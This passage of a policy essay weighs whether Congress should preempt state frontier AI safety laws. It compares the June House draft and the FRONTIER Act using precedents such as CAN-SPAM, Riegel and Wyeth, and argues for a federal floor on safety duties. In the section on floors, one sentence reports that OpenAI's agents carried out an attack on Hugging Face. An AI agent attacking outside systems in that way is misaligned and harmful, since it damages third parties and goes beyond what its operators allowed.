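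A developer would say the state's rule regulates development. The draft's definition of development, which Bullock quotes, covers what a developer does to a model before deployment, including "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment" whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. The state's test happens before release, and a developer whose chatbot fails may have to retrain the model.

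The state would call the rule a regulation of use, since it applies only to companies that offer the chatbot to residents. The draft does not preempt laws on the "offering, or use" of AI products, as quoted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Because a chatbot is a product built around a model, the company might be able to fix it without changing the model, by adding a filter that blocks dangerous answers.

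The developer's best precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, while federal law barred states from adding to its rules on how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court unanimously blocked the ban because it worked as "a command to slaughterhouses". A ban on offering untested chatbots is arguably a command to test them. But Bullock acknowledges that the federal meat law displaced more state law than the draft would. He expects courts to strike down state laws that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop a model. Under that test, courts would uphold the chatbot rule if a filter is enough to fix the problem.

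The "development" label most helps a company that trains its own model and sells its own chatbot, because it could skip the state's test. The "use" label helps the state and the chatbot's users. A startup that builds a chatbot on a licensed model might have to run the test under either label. Even under the "development" label, the state could argue that its rule binds a business that trains nothing, because the draft defines development as something "a developer" does. The startup would then compete with a much larger supplier that could sell its own chatbot untested. It might respond by fine-tuning the licensed model slightly and calling itself a developer.

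The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this argument because it displaces state law by subject instead of by stage. The table shows how four versions of a chatbot rule for adults would probably fare:

| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must test models for self-harm advice before release | Displaced | Stays |
| No company may offer an untested chatbot | Disputed | Stays |
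| A company is liable if its chatbot encourages self-harm | Stays | Stays |
| Developers must tell the state when a chatbot encourages self-harm | Stays | Disputed |

The last row shows a drafting problem in the FRONTIER Act. Its list of displaced subjects includes reports to governments about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives. Because those incidents don't have to be catastrophic, a developer could use the clause against a state rule on reporting injuries to chatbot users, even though the bill's own reporting duty covers only critical safety incidents. The exemption for minors would save only a rule about children. Congress could fix this by displacing state reporting rules only for incidents that developers must report federally.

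The June draft needs more revision. One option is to copy the federal spam law of 2003, which displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. Bullock reads that word to mean that courts should look only at a state law's text. Companies could then no longer argue that a law is preempted because of its indirect effects, but states could avoid preemption by wording their laws carefully. Naming the displaced statutes would be clearer. Bullock thinks much of the opposition would fade if the sponsors showed that the draft displaces only the state frontier safety laws.

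Congress could also tell courts how to interpret an ambiguous preemption clause. Jung quotes Anthropic's view that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". Without such an instruction, even a company that expects to lose in the end can use a vague clause to delay a state law. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, notes that the 2025 moratorium would have let private companies sue to enforce it, which could have tied up state laws for years.

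### Who gets the protection and who owes the duty

The FRONTIER Act protects more companies from state law than it regulates. Its preemption clause covers any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, but its safety duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 would owe no federal incident reports, and no state could require them either. A state can currently respond to such a developer by lowering its own threshold. The bill would prevent this, making it safer for developers to stay just below the federal threshold.

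The same thing happens at the higher thresholds. Ivy, the invented developer with high revenue but only $800 million in AI spending over three years, must publish a safety framework under state law. The FRONTIER Act would displace that duty without imposing a federal one, because Ivy spends less than $1 billion. Ivy would also have a reason to keep its spending just under $1 billion. If the new Under Secretary of Commerce later raised the thresholds, more companies would lose their federal duties but keep their protection from the states.

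A narrower clause would preempt a state duty only for a developer that has a matching federal duty. Small developers might then face many state rules while the largest followed a single federal rule. Congress could reduce that burden by barring states from requiring more of small developers than federal law requires of large ones.

The bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers, and the word "new" could also cause disputes. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. A developer would reply that the bill stops states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. The sponsors could settle this by deleting "new".

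### A federal ceiling that arrives just in time

In September 2003, California banned unsolicited commercial email to people who had not agreed to receive it, and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. On December 16, President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act, which also took effect on January 1 and displaced most of California's law. The federal act let companies send unsolicited email until the recipient told them to stop, and it gave ordinary recipients no right to sue.

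Email marketers therefore never had to comply with California's rule. When a strict state law has a start date, companies have until then to get a weaker federal law passed. If the federal law is a ceiling, states can't then restore their stricter rules. If CAN-SPAM had been a floor, marketers would have gained little from it in California.

A statute can set a ceiling for some duties and a floor for others. Congress could require every state to accept the same federal incident form, since fifty different forms would add work without improving safety. It could still let a state demand the form sooner or require reports of less serious incidents. A developer would then have less reason to fight state laws over paperwork, but it could not use the uniform form to escape a stricter safety rule.

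### When state law stops and when it can return

CAN-SPAM put a federal rule in place the same day it displaced California's, but the federal law on genetically modified food left a long gap. Vermont's labeling requirement took effect in July 2016, and less than a month later, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins, President Obama signed a law barring state labels. The weaker federal labels did not become mandatory until January 2022, about five and a half years later.

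The FRONTIER Act would create a shorter gap, since state duties would end at once and the first federal safety frameworks would be due a year later. A developer could schedule a risky release for that year. It could also sue over the federal rules that the new duties depend on, because it would lose nothing from the delay once the state laws were gone. AVERI, which promotes outside auditing, asks Congress not to preempt state laws "until their federal replacements are ready", according to *What They’re Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

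Better still, the clause could keep each developer under state law until it published its own federal framework. A company that wanted relief from state law would then have a reason to finish its framework early and to help the government write its rules on time.

Under the June draft, preemption and most federal safety duties would end together after three years, so companies that disliked both could simply wait. If only the preemption expired, companies would have to ask Congress to renew it, and members could demand updated duties in exchange. But industries are good at winning renewals. Congress first banned state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

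Even a short period of preemption can matter. Bullock worries less about the state laws that the June draft would cancel than about those it would stop states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when AI may be much more dangerous.

### Suits by injured people: Riegel and Wyeth

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. He and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under New York law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter, and a federal statute bars states from setting any safety "requirement" for medical devices that differs from or adds to the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a verdict for the Riegels would be such a requirement, so federal law blocked the suit.

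A year later the Court went the other way in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug, and a Vermont jury awarded her about $7 million. The FDA had approved the drug and its label too, but Congress had written no similar preemption clause for prescription drugs. The Court upheld the verdict 6–3 because Wyeth, as a brand-name drugmaker, was free to strengthen its own label.

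Riegel would probably have had a better chance if the device statute had expressly preserved injury suits. The Court also protected only devices that the FDA had examined closely. In 1996 it had let a suit proceed over a pacemaker that the agency had cleared because it resembled older products. That review took about 20 hours on average, while full approval took about 1,200. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices by the short route and fully approved only 32. A device maker could therefore get protection from many lawsuits by going through full approval. That is better for the public than letting Kalshi certify its own contracts, though patients still lose if the agency misses a danger.

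Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, points out that the device clause is broad and that the federal rules behind it are correspondingly detailed. An AI statute that copied the clause without the 1,200 hours of review would protect developers from injury suits but lead to little safety work in return.

The House bills mostly avoid displacing common law claims. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says that the June draft expressly preserves common law remedies. The FRONTIER Act preserves "generally applicable laws" but does not mention the common law, and it displaces any "other requirement" about disclosing catastrophic risks. A developer sued for failing to warn of such a risk could cite *Riegel* to argue that a verdict against it would impose such a requirement. The developer would probably lose, because negligence law is generally applicable, but Congress could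 avoid years of litigation by adding the words "including common law".

Courts can also read a savings clause more narrowly than its words suggest. CAN-SPAM preserves state laws against "falsity or deception" in commercial email, but in 2006 the Fourth Circuit held that this clause did not save claims brought under an Oklahoma law about false but unimportant details in email headers. The savings clause in *Geier*, the airbag case, did not save the suit either. To protect injury suits from the obstacle argument used there, Congress would have to state that an AI statute does not preempt any state law by implication.

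### State enforcers and federal waivers

Congress can set one national rule and still let states enforce it. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe the 1990 nutrition labeling law as a compromise of this kind. Food companies wanted to avoid differing state labeling rules, and states feared weak federal enforcement. Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change.

Extra enforcers can make action against a violation much more likely. If federal officials act on one violation in ten, and three states each independently act on one in five, the chance that somebody acts on a given violation rises from 10% to 54%. If a friendly administration stops enforcing the rule, the chance is still 49%.

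A company will naturally look for the most lenient enforcer. CAN-SPAM makes this easier by barring a state from suing while a federal case over the same violation is pending. The June draft would similarly pause the state's case. Congress could let states proceed if the federal case has not reached trial within a year, and specify that a federal settlement does not end the states' claims.

Companies could also use waivers to avoid rules. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask the White House science office for relief from federal regulations that hinder an AI product. A waiver would last two years, and companies could renew it for up to ten years in total. Alvarez describes the bill as allowing the suspension of any federal rules that AI companies say are holding them back. Cruz presented it alongside a framework that included limits on state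 AI laws.

A federal ceiling combined with waivers could be worse than either alone. Suppose one law sets a ceiling that displaces a state's audit rule, and a company then uses another law to get a waiver from the federal regulations that say what an audit must include. The company would be free of the state rule, and its federal audit duty would have little content. Congress could prevent this by excluding safety duties from waivers, or by reviving the state duty for any company that holds a waiver.

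Such waivers have reasonable uses. A rule written for human drivers or doctors may make no sense for an AI system, and a supervised trial can show whether the rule is needed. Alvarez, a critic of preemption, mentions Utah's own regulatory sandbox among the approaches states have tried. The danger comes mainly from letting the applicant choose which rules to suspend.

A waiver can also go to a state that wants to be stricter. When Congress displaced state rules on car emissions in 1967, it let only California apply for an exemption. More than a dozen other states later adopted California's standards, so carmakers faced two sets of rules instead of fifty. A similar exemption for one or two states with experience of AI safety law would limit the number of sets of rules while allowing some competition. But it would depend on the federal government's consent, and California has lost the waivers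 for its recent vehicle rules.

### What do differing state laws cost?

The best-known estimate of the cost of a patchwork of state laws comes from privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors federal preemption, estimated that if all fifty states passed different privacy laws, out-of-state businesses would face about $100 billion a year in costs. That estimate is a poor guide to the cost of state frontier safety laws, because fewer than half the states had passed a privacy law by the end of 2025, and because privacy laws cover businesses of nearly every kind, while frontier safety laws cover only a handful of developers.

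Counting AI laws also exaggerates their burden. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI in 2024. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 regulated AI in political advertising. Sixteen states set up bodies to study AI, and 15 funded research programs. Only Colorado passed a law that significantly regulated how companies develop AI, and the state has since replaced it.

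The number of state laws that bind frontier developers has grown since then but is still small. Besides the three state frontier safety laws, Bullock's list of measures that affect development includes California's rule on disclosing training data, Texas's ban on building systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps some chatbot laws, such as Idaho's. The three frontier laws require mostly the same documents, and a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours can meet both reporting deadlines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report that covers events through June 2026, finds that the state bills that became law mostly match what the industry already does.

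A national ceiling saves a company only the cost of the differences between state laws, because the company must still meet the federal version of the requirements those laws share. In a hypothetical example, the shared requirements cost $10 million a year and each state's unique requirements add $500,000. Complying in three states then costs $11.5 million, and a ceiling saves $1.5 million, or 13%. If twenty states each required a different safety test costing $5 million, the total would be $110 million and a ceiling would save $100 million, or 91%. Today's frontier laws look much more like the three-state case.

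### One ceiling or a floor

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that Congress should act before the second case arrives. AI models are a national product, expensive to develop and cheap to sell to one more customer, so making separate versions for separate states would waste a lot of money. Conflicting rules can also be dangerous. Congress created a single aviation agency in 1958 after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under different rules. But the frontier laws do not conflict in this way, and a floor could include a clause displacing any state rule that a company could not obey without breaking the federal rule or another state's.

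Effects across state lines are a better argument for federal duties than for a ceiling. A state with lax rules can expose people elsewhere to an attack by a model trained there, and a federal floor would fix that. A ceiling solves the opposite problem, where one large state imposes costs on everyone. Vermont's food labels are a good example, because most experts saw no added danger in the food and other states were considering similar laws. SB 53 is hard to describe the same way, because OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen it.

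The federal government has its clearest advantage in national security, since it has classified intelligence, weapons scientists and powers that no state has. Bullock writes that in June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He sees this as proof that Congress should create a proper procedure. He also doubts that Illinois can prevent developers from shopping for lenient auditors, because it gave no agency explicit power to write audit rules. These are strong reasons to build a federal regulator, but that regulator could do all of this work while state laws stayed in force.

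The main argument for a floor is that states can correct mistakes faster. Within a year of SB 53's passage, New York had shortened the reporting deadline and Illinois had added audits. Bullock fears that a federal ceiling would lock in the rules of 2026 because Congress struggles to pass legislation. Supporters of a ceiling can reasonably answer that the same gridlock would keep bad state laws in place. But Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, and Congress overrode Vermont within a month once the food industry was alarmed enough.

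The case for letting states experiment is weaker for frontier safety than for other areas of AI regulation. If two states regulate hiring software differently, researchers can compare who gets hired. Catastrophes are too rare to compare this way, and the three frontier laws are so alike that there would be little to compare anyway. States can still learn whether audits find problems or whether a 72-hour deadline produces useful reports. Congress also borrowed heavily from state laws for both House bills.

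A floor also keeps stronger state protections in place if the federal agency is weak. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would administer the June draft, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. After the OCC displaced state lending laws in 2004, borrowers had only a thin federal rule to protect them. State laws can also fall short, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But a floor, unlike a ceiling, lets a state improve its law after such a failure.

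State legislators of both parties seem to agree. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress in June to remove preemption from the draft. The legislators have an interest in keeping their own powers, but the objection isn't only a Democratic one.

On present evidence, a floor makes more sense than a ceiling for safety duties, because state frontier laws are few and similar, and the federal agency that would replace them has no record yet. A ceiling makes more sense for forms, definitions and testing methods, where differences between states cost money without protecting anyone. If states start demanding incompatible changes to the models themselves, the case for a ceiling on those demands will get stronger too.

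### Two guides to when Congress should preempt

In *AI Federalism*, Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, made four proposals about preemption. Preemption should match the scope of the federal policy that comes with it. It should cover narrow, well-understood categories of state law. If Congress wants no regulation of a subject, it should decide that deliberately. Preemption should also leave room for federal and state powers to keep changing, perhaps by lasting only two years.

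He supports this with history. The 1978 law that deregulated the airlines left states free to regulate matters such as airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. For electric power, nobody in the 1880s could have correctly divided authority in advance. Cities were the main regulators at first, states took over from 1907, and Congress claimed authority over interstate wholesale sales in 1935.

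This gradual method is historically normal, but it may be too slow for AI. Dividing authority over electricity took half a century, and Bullock notes that ChatGPT did not exist three years before he wrote. His two-year limit also fits badly with the time federal agencies need, because under the FRONTIER Act's schedule, one of the two years would pass before the first federal framework was due. The limit would work better if the two years began when the federal duties did.

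The FRONTIER Act does well on Bullock's first two proposals, except that it protects developers that owe no federal duty. It does poorly on the last because its preemption never expires. Bullock nevertheless called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. He evidently cares more about narrow subjects and strong duties than about an expiry date. That seems right, because a short ban on a broad category of state laws can do more harm than a long ban on a narrow category that Congress has properly replaced.

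Fu and Phillips-Robins found for the Carnegie Endowment that Congress usually replaces the state laws it displaces. Airline deregulation and the ban on internet access taxes are exceptions, but both concerned economic burdens that Congress had decided nobody should impose. Neither is a precedent for removing safety rules with a promise to write new ones later.

A federal replacement can be much weaker than the state law it displaces, or arrive years later, so the finding is less reassuring than it sounds. CAN-SPAM counts as a replacement for California's email law, and the federal food labels count as a replacement for Vermont's. A company that wants lighter duties can therefore sincerely support a federal replacement. Members of Congress need to check whether each displaced duty has a federal equivalent of similar strength, which companies it covers and when it takes effect.

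Fu and Phillips-Robins also think the best time to preempt is after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before they become entrenched. When they wrote in September 2025, three states were still considering frontier safety bills. All three now have laws, which give Congress examples to work from. But the laws agree on most points, so the conflict meant to justify a ceiling has not yet appeared.
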